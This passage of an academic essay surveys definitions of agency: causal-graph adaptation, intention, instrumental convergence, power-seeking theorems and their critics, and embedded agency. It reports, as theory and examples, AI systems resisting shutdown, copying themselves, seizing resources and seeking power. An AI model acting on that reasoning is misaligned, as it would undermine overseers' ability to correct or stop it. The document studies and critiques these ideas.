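A second algorithm then labels the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, $D$ is the mouse's decision, $U$ is its utility, and $X$ is neither. In a row of falling dominoes, no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithm finds no agents.

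The results are less obvious for an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. If an action starts leading to a worse state, the critic lowers its estimate for that action. The actor changes its behaviour only in response to the critic's estimates, so if an experimenter holds those estimates fixed, the actor behaves as before.

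The algorithm therefore finds two agents, an actor whose goal is high estimates and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Treating the critic as the only agent would imply that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, which in practice it is. A coarser graph that leaves out the estimates is also accurate, and it contains one agent, whose goal is reward. The number of agents the algorithm finds can therefore depend on how much detail the graph includes.

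Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to distinguish the effects a system is trying to have from those it merely has. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if its designers trained that model on data from past users, and people became easier to sway, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to how its recommendations change people, which is evidence that it influences them in a goal-directed way. The original graph doesn't show this because it has no mechanism variables.

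Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed this into a definition of intention. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would be just as happy to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow without water. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

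An agent can have several reasons for one action. Suppose Alice gives $100 to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and each benefit is worth $60 to her. Donating is then worth $180 to her, and keeping the money is worth $100. If keeping the money also brought her one of the benefits, it would be worth $160, and she would still donate. If it brought her two, it would be worth $220, and she would keep the money. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make the alternative at least as good. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, because it belongs to no such set.

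Under this definition, an agent also intends the steps toward its goals. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off first, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues used a behavioural version of the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning systems and language models.

### What the theorem assumes

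Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithms recover the correct graph, with the right decisions, utilities and agents, under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Linking every decision to the utilities it affects produces one connected group for each agent, separate from the others.
- Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent picks a policy that maximises its expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
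- When several policies are equally good, the agent has a fixed order of preference among them.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The fixed order of preference excludes changes that have no motive. If $p$ is 0.5, the mouse finds the cheese half the time whichever way it goes, and a mouse that switched sides for no reason would seem to be responding to the ice.

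The assumption about incoming terminal arrows is close to the definition of agency itself, so the theorem shows that the procedure works if agents are what the definition describes, but it can't show that the definition is right. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds a decision if the graph includes something the decision-maker cares about enough to change its policy and the experimenter can make changes that the decision-maker can learn about and respond to. However, it may also mislabel some variables as decisions.

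The algorithm can mistake two agents for one when they want the same thing. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a person whose preferences it doesn't know and has to infer them from what the person does. They have the same utility, so terminal arrows connect all their decisions, and the algorithm treats them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this by also considering what each agent knows when it decides.

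The algorithm can also miss an agent completely. Suppose a teacher who wants a tidy classroom gives a gold star to pupils who have tidied up. Giving the star is no burden to the teacher and comes too late to affect the tidying, but pupils tidy up because they know the teacher's policy. If an experimenter holds the pupils' policies fixed, changing whether the teacher gives stars doesn't affect the teacher's utility, so the algorithm classifies the teacher's decision as a chance variable. This is a serious gap because threats, promises and reputations often work in this way.

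The procedure would also take a lot of computation. A graph with 20 ordinary variables also has 20 mechanism variables, so every comparison between two variables holds the other 38 fixed. Even with two possible values for each, that makes $2^{38}$ combinations, or about 275 billion. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, but they rely on further assumptions.

### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the original definition, later criticised it for not specifying what makes a variable a mechanism. They give the example of a mouse that can smell or see where the cheese is. Two models of this example have the same causal structure and describe essentially the same situation, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the one with separate mechanism variables for the mouse's policy and its surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues also object that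 the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer and that the algorithm is theoretical, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a score that researchers can compute.

A partial answer comes from an appendix to *Discovering Agents*, which derives a mechanised graph from a repeated choice. Suppose a gambler picks one of several slot machines ($X^1$), gets a payout ($U^1$) and then picks again. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first, so the graph has this path:

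$$\tilde U^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde X^2$$

The machines' payout rates affect the first payout, which affects the policy in the second round. Removing the first round's choice and payout from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the first round's payout rates, $\tilde U^1$, to the second round's policy, $\tilde X^2$. The payout rates are the same in both rounds, so the last step merges the two rounds' mechanisms, which gives an arrow from the payout rates to the policy. This arrow summarises what the gambler learns from earlier rounds.

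This gives mechanism variables a clear meaning when a situation repeats. They are whatever stays the same long enough for a system to learn about it. This definition is less helpful for one-time decisions. People can still adapt in that case because someone can tell them what has changed, but a bacterium may have no way of receiving that information.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room when it is on. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat to switch the device on when the room is hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

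They also conclude that the trained network with frozen weights isn't an agent, because its policy generally won't change if its actions start to have different effects. They do count the training process as an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

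The firm clearly passes this test. The ball in the valley fails because it responds only to the slope beneath it, so reshaping the valley further down wouldn't change which way the ball starts to roll. The sphex wasp also fails if she goes on checking her burrow however often an entomologist moves the caterpillar. Evolution would presumably have produced a different routine if caterpillars often moved while wasps were underground, so her agency, like the thermostat's, belongs mostly to the process that made her. A guided missile follows an evasive target, but it fails too, because it would keep turning away from the target if someone reversed its steering.

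The chess program is harder to classify. If a rule of chess changes, the program plays by the old rules until someone edits the rules stored in its memory. It then searches under the new rules and plays differently, though its search method hasn't changed. Whether it has adapted depends on whether we describe the edit as informing the program or as rebuilding it. We don't normally have this problem with people, because telling someone about a change is clearly different from operating on their brain.

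Including the creation process explains why the thermostat does something sensible, but for some purposes it seems to put agency in the wrong place. The thermostat's designers may have retired years ago, and nothing that happens to the heater now will make them redesign it. They would have adapted only to a change they knew about before they built it. The thermostat is what heats the room, and a search for agents in the house would not find its designers.

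This also includes the bottle cap, because its designer would have made it larger if bottles had wider necks. Anything that someone built or selected for a purpose is part of an agent in this sense. The definition therefore clearly distinguishes agents from other systems only after an observer has decided whether to include their history.

The goal of the creation process may also differ from what the finished system does. The network that learned to reach red doors, for example, was trained in mazes where every door was red. If the training process rewarded reaching doors, it would have adapted to blue doors by producing a network that went to those. But the frozen network may head for any red object it finds. Someone trying to predict the network's behavior needs to know what it does now, and might be misled by the goal of its training process.

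The choice of variables can hide the creation process. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If the graph includes all three steps, the algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and the correctness of the readings as a utility. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer itself as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the graph leaves out the readings instead, the algorithm labels a particular kind of thermometer as the designer's goal. Each answer is reasonable for its own graph, but labeling the thermometer as a decision means only that somebody made it, not that it is an agent.

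### Adapting within a single run

A system with frozen weights can sometimes still adapt its behaviour. In their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that adaptation happens on different timescales. A species in a cold climate may evolve thicker fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. A language model learns during training, but it can also learn from its prompt.

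*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes close to directly measuring whether a system's policy depends on that policy's effects. It introduces turn-based games without instructions or a stated objective, so the player has to work out what each action does and how to win. *Schema* (2026) describes a system that plays these games with up to seven available actions. Using the model Fable 5, it completed all 25 games in fewer actions than the human baseline, with 57% of the human total across 183 levels. It can do this without changing the model's weights because what it learns during a game affects its later moves.

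People and AI systems may differ in how they describe what they have learned. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compares recordings of people thinking aloud during these games with records of AI systems playing them. Half of the 144 successful human runs contained qualitative descriptions, compared with 14.3% of 119 successful runs by three AI systems. The definition requires only that the policy adapts, so this difference doesn't matter to it.

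It is less clear whether the policy adapts in these games. If a policy maps everything a system has observed so far to an action, then a network with frozen weights has the same policy throughout, and discovering what a button does is one more observation. The gambler could also be a fixed program that tracks payouts, but Kenton and colleagues' construction treats its policy as changing from one round to the next. The rule that the program follows within a round changes with what it learned in earlier rounds.

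Whether a network counts as an agent therefore depends on where one round ends and the next begins. Its policy is fixed if the whole game is one round, but adapts if each level is a round and the network uses what it learned on one level to play the next. The second description seems better for a system that discovers what its actions do, and it means that such a system can be an agent even if its training process isn't counted as part of it. A network that would repeat one learned routine whatever its buttons did still doesn't qualify.

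This kind of adaptation can be very simple. A thermostat could reverse its rule whenever the room gets colder while the heater is on. This would work if the heater cooled the room, but the thermostat would also reverse its rule if the heater were disconnected on a cold night, when reversing does no good. It therefore responds to the weather even when its choices have no effects, so it fails the test of cutting the decision's effects. A better design would compare how the temperature changes with the heater on and off, and reverse its rule only if the heater made the room colder. That thermostat seems to meet the definition, although most people would probably consider it only slightly more of an agent than an ordinary one.

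Treating adaptation as a matter of degree makes this result less awkward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can handle. Measuring how it adapts to changes in its goal would show how retargetable it is. After someone reverses the cheese, for example, a mouse that keeps going right gets cheese 30% of the time instead of 70%. If it takes ten days to switch, it loses an average of four pieces of cheese. An ordinary thermostat never adapts to a reversed heater, so its losses grow for as long as the heater stays reversed.

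A system that adapts well enough to enough changes must have accurate information about how its world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that someone who knows the best policy for every mixture of changes to the environment can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects utility. The proof works by finding the point where the best choice switches, as does Richens and colleagues' method for recovering a world model from choices between goals.

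In the mouse example, suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left on a randomly chosen fraction $m$ of days, and on the other days leaves it with its usual 90% chance of being on the right. Overall, the cheese is on the right with probability $0.9(1-m)$. The mouse learns $m$ but never finds out which days the experimenter picked. Its best choice switches to left when $m$ passes 4/9, because the cheese is then on the right less than half the time. If $q$ is the cheese's usual probability of being on the right, an observer who sees the mouse switch at 4/9 can solve $q(1 - 4/9) = 1/2$ to get $q = 0.9$ without ever looking at the cheese.

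### The future affecting the past

In a mechanised graph, arrows into an agent's policy can seem to run backward in time. The mouse chooses before it slips or gets any cheese, yet arrows run from the mechanisms of these later events to the mechanism of its choice. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already described agency this way in *Saving Time* (2021). His shortest definition is that "agency is time travel", because what would happen later influences what an agent does now. Kenton and colleagues consider their definition a close match for his.

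Garrabrant explains the apparent backward causation by distinguishing the agent's abstract model of the consequences, which comes before the choice, from the physical consequences, which come after it. The model can be wrong. If someone moves the cheese to the left overnight without the mouse's knowledge, the mouse still goes right in the morning because it acts on the consequences it expects. The arrows in the slot machine example have a similar explanation. They summarise what the gambler learned from past payouts, and those payouts affect the next choice in the ordinary way.

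The two definitions differ over whether the agent needs a model. Garrabrant's agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis. Kenton and colleagues require only that the policy would adapt. It could do so because a designer planned it, because a gambler repeated what had paid off, or because evolution removed the animals that did worse. Evolution adapts a species to its surroundings without predicting anything, so it fits Kenton and colleagues' definition much better than Garrabrant's.

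Garrabrant was mainly interested in cases where this loop causes trouble, such as *Newcomb's problem*. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that a person will take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. The predictor acts before the person chooses, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one would, yet people who take only the closed one nearly always end up richer. Garrabrant wants to say that an abstract model of the person's action comes before the predictor fills the box, even though the action itself comes afterward.

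A mechanised graph can represent this with an arrow that runs directly from the person's policy to the prediction, rather than through the act of choosing. The gold stars example has the same structure, because the pupils respond to the teacher's policy before the teacher acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses these graphs to describe how theories of rational choice differ. But Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents don't exploit such arrows, so it doesn't cover someone who leaves the $1,000 behind because their policy affects the prediction.

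Garrabrant also doubts that standard causal models can fully represent agency. If a graph includes both a detailed event and an abstract summary of it, the arrow should run from the event to the summary, because the details determine the summary. But an agent's abstract model of the consequences comes before the detailed consequences, which suggests an arrow in the opposite direction. Kenton and colleagues avoid this difficulty by advising modellers to choose variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another, which keeps an event and its summary out of the same graph. Garrabrant began developing a different mathematical framework, *finite factored sets*, in the hope of representing both together.

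## Agents as accumulators of resources

A mouse that wants cheese and a firm that wants profit both do better if they survive, learn about their surroundings and have plenty of food or money. Several researchers have argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek such things. Kokotajlo used this argument to define an agent as a process that gathers useful resources and uses them to gather more.

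*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because they would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it could not play chess while unplugged. It also has reasons to break into other machines, copy itself and take other people's resources. An ordinary chess program does none of this because it models only the game, whereas the robot can also predict what will happen to itself.

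Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea *instrumental convergence*. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that is useful for almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent has for its own sake. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. These goals have exceptions. An agent might deliberately adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently, then digests part of its brain because it needs it less.

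### Planning to plan better

*P₂B* argues that all these goals are cases of one maxim, "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal". The title is a recursive abbreviation of "plan to P₂B better". It contains itself, much as a good plan often contains a step that leads to better plans.

An agent that preserves itself keeps a planner with its goal in existence, and guarding its goal keeps that planner working toward it. Cognitive enhancement improves the planner, while resources and technology give it better actions to choose from. An agent can also add planners by recruiting followers or building successors. The same reasoning applies to small actions. Someone reading a phone while walking through a building glances up at a door to see where the handle is, and can then plan where to put their hand.

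Kumar and Kokotajlo explain that a planner with no obvious way to reach its goal passes the job on, usually to its own future self, and tries to leave that future self closer to the goal or better equipped. A planner that only prepared would never achieve anything, so they add that it should act on its goal directly whenever it sees an obvious way. They also expect some agents to come to want money or survival for its own sake, because rules of thumb like "get money" work so often.

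One reader of the essay thought it was a stretch to say that resources serve planning. We could just as easily say that planning serves resources, since a better plan lets an agent use resources it couldn't use before. This objection matters for a definition of agency because it affects whether the definition should start with the planner or with the growing pile of resources. The reader suspected it was nitpicking, and for predicting what agents will seek, it probably is.

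### Like a fire

Kokotajlo originally defined an agent as a chain reaction that takes in data, money, power and similar resources and produces more of them. A fire is a chain reaction too, since it takes in heat, fuel and oxygen and produces more heat, which ignites more fuel. *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) describes the agent's loop as a learner connected to a planner. The planner chooses actions that bring the learner more useful data and the planner more resources, and then the process repeats. For example, a shopkeeper who records what sells can order more of it, use the profit to open a second shop and learn from the records of both. Some resources can shrink during a cycle, as cash does when the shopkeeper opens the second shop.

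Kokotajlo required planning because many chain reactions soon stop. Baking soda and vinegar fizz for a few seconds, while a fire can spread to almost anything that burns. Planning makes the loop more general still, because a planner can work out how to use a resource that is new to it. If umbrellas stop selling, the shopkeeper can think of something else to sell. A shopkeeper who only copies successful neighbours can also grow, but will fall behind when there is nobody worth copying.

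That comparison led Kokotajlo to loosen the definition in 2022. In the later version, the feedback loop itself matters most. We tend to find planners in the middle of the largest loops, and smaller loops can form around systems that merely imitate or learn from experience. Kokotajlo calls this an empirical claim about our world and the whole theory "a beta version at best".

Small differences in how fast self-reinforcing loops grow can lead to large differences in their size. Suppose that one loop grows by 10% a day and another, which starts at a hundredth of the size, grows by 20%. The smaller one overtakes the larger after 53 days, unless they run out of fuel first. Kokotajlo uses similar reasoning to argue that AI agents could end up with most resources even if they are only slightly better than people at accumulating them.

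One advantage of this definition is that an observer can apply it without knowing the agent's goal. Kokotajlo compares an agent to a car, which carries its passengers as dead weight for most of the journey. An agent with a difficult goal can similarly set it aside while accumulating resources, then spend them on the goal at the end. Until then, an agent that wants to cure a disease may look much like one that wants to build a monument.

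Kokotajlo used the word "agency" because these chain reactions seemed important and close enough to the ordinary idea. He did not claim that his account captures everything people mean by the word.

### A measure of power

Money, data and computing time have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether a system that trades one for another has gained. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure all of them by what they allow an agent to achieve. They describe the environment as a set of states, and a goal as a reward function $R$ that gives a number of points for each step spent in each state. The power of a state is how well an agent that starts there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

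$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

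Suppose the robot vacuum can be in three states: on square A, on square B or switched off. From either square it can stay, move to the other square or switch itself off, but once it is off it stays off. Take a reward function that gives 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for off, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From A, the best policy is to move to B and stay there, which earns 0.2 + 8.1 = 8.3. Subtracting the 0.2 for A and dividing by 9 gives 0.9, the reward for B. From off, the same calculation gives 0.5.

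We compute a state's power by averaging the highest reward the robot can reach from it across reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot on A or B can always reach the highest of the three rewards, which averages 3/4. A robot that is off gets only the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. If a broken wheel trapped the robot on A, it could only stay there or switch off, so its power would be 2/3.

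The result depends on which reward functions we include. If we included only the function that rewards being off, all three states would be equally powerful, because a robot on A or B can switch itself off in one step. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 can be arranged in six ways. Switching off is best in the two arrangements that give 0.9 to off, and staying on is best in the other four.

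Their theorems extend this to much larger environments. Roughly, if the options that one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of the options that another leaves open, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will also tend to avoid getting stuck in any one state. If the robot had 1,000 places to stay, including off, off would be best in only one arrangement in 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. The best long-run policy therefore avoids dying immediately under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

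Seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state is a detour for most goals, so an agent that always maximised its power would often do worse than one that went straight to its goal.

The measure also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Anybody who buys a lottery ticket then has the power to win, because some policy picks the right numbers. An appendix to the paper replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. Its example has five final states, two of which can be reached only by finding a single action among $10^{10^{10}}$. With random rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the environment has a power of 1/2. One that has learned to reach the three easy states has 3/4,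 and one that can reach all five has 5/6. This version is closer to Kokotajlo's idea of accumulation, because an agent can gain power by learning, without moving or acquiring anything else.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal and that real agents seldom see the whole state of their environment. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so counting every arrangement of rewards equally may poorly predict what they will build. Turner and colleagues' model has states but no separate stock of resources, and the claim that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents is only a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources more directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, but Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*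 that they have to assume particular rules for how using resources in one step generates resources for the next.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people. Thorstad also doubts that counting the possible arrangements of an agent's values predicts anything. Suppose someone could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values helping most. Of the 24 ways to reassign the four values to these actions, 18 favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that this person was lucky not to become a criminal.

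In another argument, Thorstad replaces the off state with *Dreamland*, a network of harmless states that the agent can't leave. If the robot vacuum could enter a Dreamland with ten states, in each of which it counts sheep, 10 of its 12 possible states would be there. By the same counting argument, five out of six arrangements would send it to Dreamland in the long run. If real agents would behave that way, designers could easily make them harmless. If they would instead see that ten ways of counting sheep are much like being off, we can't predict what they will do from the number of states.

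These objections seem right about trained systems, because training doesn't pick goals by shuffling rewards, and nothing in the model represents training. They are less damaging to the claim that power is useful for most goals. But that claim isn't enough to support a definition of agency based on accumulation, which requires agents to actually gather resources.

### Is it trivial?

Kumar and Kokotajlo admit that they define planning and "better" so broadly that their maxim may be true by definition. They defend it as a useful frame for questions about agency, though they don't consider it interesting on its own. That defence is fair, but a maxim defended this way provides no evidence that real systems accumulate anything.

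Critics have made the same complaint about power. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies by defining power without reference to the agent's ends. On this definition, an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, and increases when that set expands. If the set expands in every direction, any expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will prefer the larger set.

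This implies that such an agent will take risks to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful position is worth 0.8, and failing to reach that position would leave it with an outcome worth 0. The agent should try if the chance of failure is below 25%, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The definition also explains why survival is useful. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, which a living agent could usually also bring about by doing nothing.

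However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of options contains the other. Counting the options doesn't reliably predict which choice an agent will make either. In Tarsney's example, one path gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Another path offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent should take the first path if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second if it prefers outcome 2. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, both paths are equally likely, although the second offers twice as many lotteries. Tarsney concludes that power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and may predict little in ordinary situations.

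### A table that seeks power

A reader of *P₂B* objected that a table can seek power but never improve its planning. Turner and colleagues' work supports this objection, because the policies in their theorems are tables that list an action for every state. If the reader is right, convergent instrumental goals can't all be cases of planning better.

The reader who replied that such a table counts as a planner also argued that it can improve its planning by taking actions that help with whatever goal the intentional stance would ascribe to it. For example, a delivery robot's table might send the robot to the charger when its battery is low and to a noticeboard before each delivery. The table doesn't change, but the robot now has a full battery and knows the address, so the next entry it uses can be a better one. The reader also suggested that Kumar and Kokotajlo are describing a computation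 that different algorithms can carry out, rather than one algorithm that has to improve.

This saves the maxim but weakens it, because "better planning" need now mean only being in a better position to reach the goal, which is very close to what Turner and colleagues call power. A table also can't respond to a resource that its entries don't cover. If the delivery robot finds a bicycle and no entry mentions bicycles, the robot will leave it where it is, while a real planner might work out how to use it. The objection therefore counts more against the maxim than against Kokotajlo's reason for putting planners at the centre of the largest loops.

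### Definition or symptom?

A system can be good at planning and accumulate very little. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even this agent might gather resources forever to keep checking that there really are 32, but only if checking uses up nothing it values. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 points, each check subtracts 0.01 points, and after one check there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, which each further check reduces tenfold. A second check is worth 0.9 points and a third 0.09, but a fourth is worth only 0.009, less than the 0.01 it subtracts, so the agent stops after three. It has made a plan and carried it out, but under Kokotajlo's definition it counted as an agent at most while it was collecting wire.

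Other systems accumulate resources without planning. A crystal in a salt solution collects material, and each new layer gives it more surface to collect the next. A colony of bacteria that doubles every 20 minutes grows a millionfold in under seven hours. Kokotajlo's original definition excludes both because neither contains a planner. The looser definition probably includes the bacteria as a weak case, since they sense food and move toward it using rules that worked for their ancestors.

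It is harder to say why the looser definition should exclude the crystal. Omohundro's list of basic resources includes matter and free energy, and a growing crystal gathers matter. One could reply that salt locked in a crystal has few uses, whereas money and data are useful for almost any goal. But then whether something counts as a resource depends on whose goals it could serve, so we need some idea of an agent before we can apply the definition. Requiring a planner avoids this difficulty, but then what counts as an agent depends mostly on planning rather than on accumulating resources.

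Kokotajlo defines agents as planners that *succeed* in setting off the chain reaction, which creates a different problem when a planner fails. Suppose two shopkeepers plan equally well, but one is in a growing town and the other in a declining one. If one shop's resources grow by 10% a year and the other's shrink by 10%, after ten years the first has 2.6 times what it started with and the second has about a third. Only the first shop's growth is a chain reaction, although the shopkeepers would have done equally well in the same town. Measuring how much a system would accumulate across many different circumstances seems better, but that measures an ability, and the resources the system has accumulated become evidence of that ability.

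Accumulating resources therefore looks more like a sign of agency than a definition of it. It is a useful sign because an observer can often see resources growing without knowing what they are for. It is also a reasonable focus for Kokotajlo's question of which kinds of system will win competitions for money, power and control of the future, since planners that are unlucky or content with what they have won't win many of them.

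The thermostat isn't an agent by this criterion because it gathers no fuel, learns nothing from one winter to the next and does nothing to stop anyone from removing it. Dennett's improved thermostat, which buys its own fuel, would come closer. But if it bought only enough to keep the room at 20 degrees, it would be a contented agent like the paperclip maker.

Firms are among the clearest agents on this definition, and Kokotajlo mentions corporations as an example. A firm uses its profits to buy equipment, hire more planners and collect data about its customers, all of which can bring in more profit. If it earns 10% a year and reinvests everything, it doubles in size in a little over seven years. A firm that pays all its profits to its shareholders may plan just as well but never grow. The shareholders may use that money to start other firms, though, and then the chain reaction continues outside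 the original firm.

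## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Most definitions of agency start from a boundary that somebody has already drawn between the agent and its environment. This avoids questions such as whether shareholders who invest a firm's profits elsewhere are part of the firm or part of its environment. Whether the firm accumulates anything depends on the answer. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer knows which part of the world is the system, and Kosoy has to know where the policy is before scoring it. The mathematics encourages starting from a boundary, because nobody can write down a policy without first listing the possible observations and actions. The "best" action is the one that scores highest under a function from actions to outcomes, which treats the action as entering the world from outside.

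### Agents that model themselves

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this picture to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. A clever enough player could hold a complete model of the game in mind, and would never have to think about their own brain, because it isn't part of the game. An *embedded agent*, by contrast, has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than the world it has to model, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same material as everything around it.

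An embedded agent has a problem simply because it is smaller than its environment. A robot vacuum with 10 bits of memory can distinguish at most 1,024 situations, but a flat with 20 squares, each clean or dirty, can be in more than a million states. In the usual theory of learning, an agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and rules them out one by one, but an embedded agent can't store even one such description.

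Hutter's AIXI has a related problem. Its guarantees hold only if the true environment is on its list of computable ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI would not be on the list, because AIXI itself isn't computable, so the guarantees would not hold there. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI treats its own policy as something no event in the world can overwrite. The obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers usually assume that this fails, but nobody had proved it, and the paper reports both positive and negative results for the repaired version.

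Demski and Garrabrant's clearest example of what goes wrong is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and how its payout is determined, and it searches for a proof that taking the $5 brings more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If a long search finds none, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

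The problem comes from the sentence *P*: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
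5. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true can also prove the sentence. So *P* does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent's mistake makes *P* true. An agent that uses probabilities can have a similar problem. To work out its chance of getting $10 if it takes the $10 bill, it can divide the probability that it takes the bill and gets $10 by the probability that it takes the bill. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it will take the $10 bill, this is 0.01/0.01, or 1, which is correct. If it is certain that it will take the $5 bill, it has to divide zero by zero, which is undefined.

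People easily take the $10, but standard theories of choice don't explain how. The video game player never faces this problem, because the game has a definite response to every button, including those the player will never press. Once the agent's decision is itself a fact about the world, "what would happen if it chose differently" no longer has an obvious meaning. Definitions of agency based on what a system would do in other circumstances, or on which of its options is best, depend on that phrase having a clear meaning.

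Copies of an agent make its boundary uncertain. Suppose two robots run the same code, have had the same experiences, and can each either keep $1 or give the other $3. A robot that counts only its own body as itself has reason to keep the $1, because it will be $1 better off whatever the other does. But the two will choose alike, so a robot that thinks of itself as controlling both bodies will give the other $3, and each will end up with $3 instead of $1.

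### Statistical boundaries

An observer may be able to find the boundary in the data if nobody supplies it. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, define it by conditional independence, which means that once we know the blanket variables' values, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. In a causal graph, the blanket of a set of variables consists of their direct causes, their direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects.

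Within a minute, the weather affects the temperature of a wall, which affects the room, which in turn affects the thermostat's sensor, then its switch and then the heater. This chain contains several Markov blankets.

| Inside | Blanket |
|---|---|
| switch | sensor, heater |
| sensor and switch | room, heater |
| room, sensor and switch | wall, heater |

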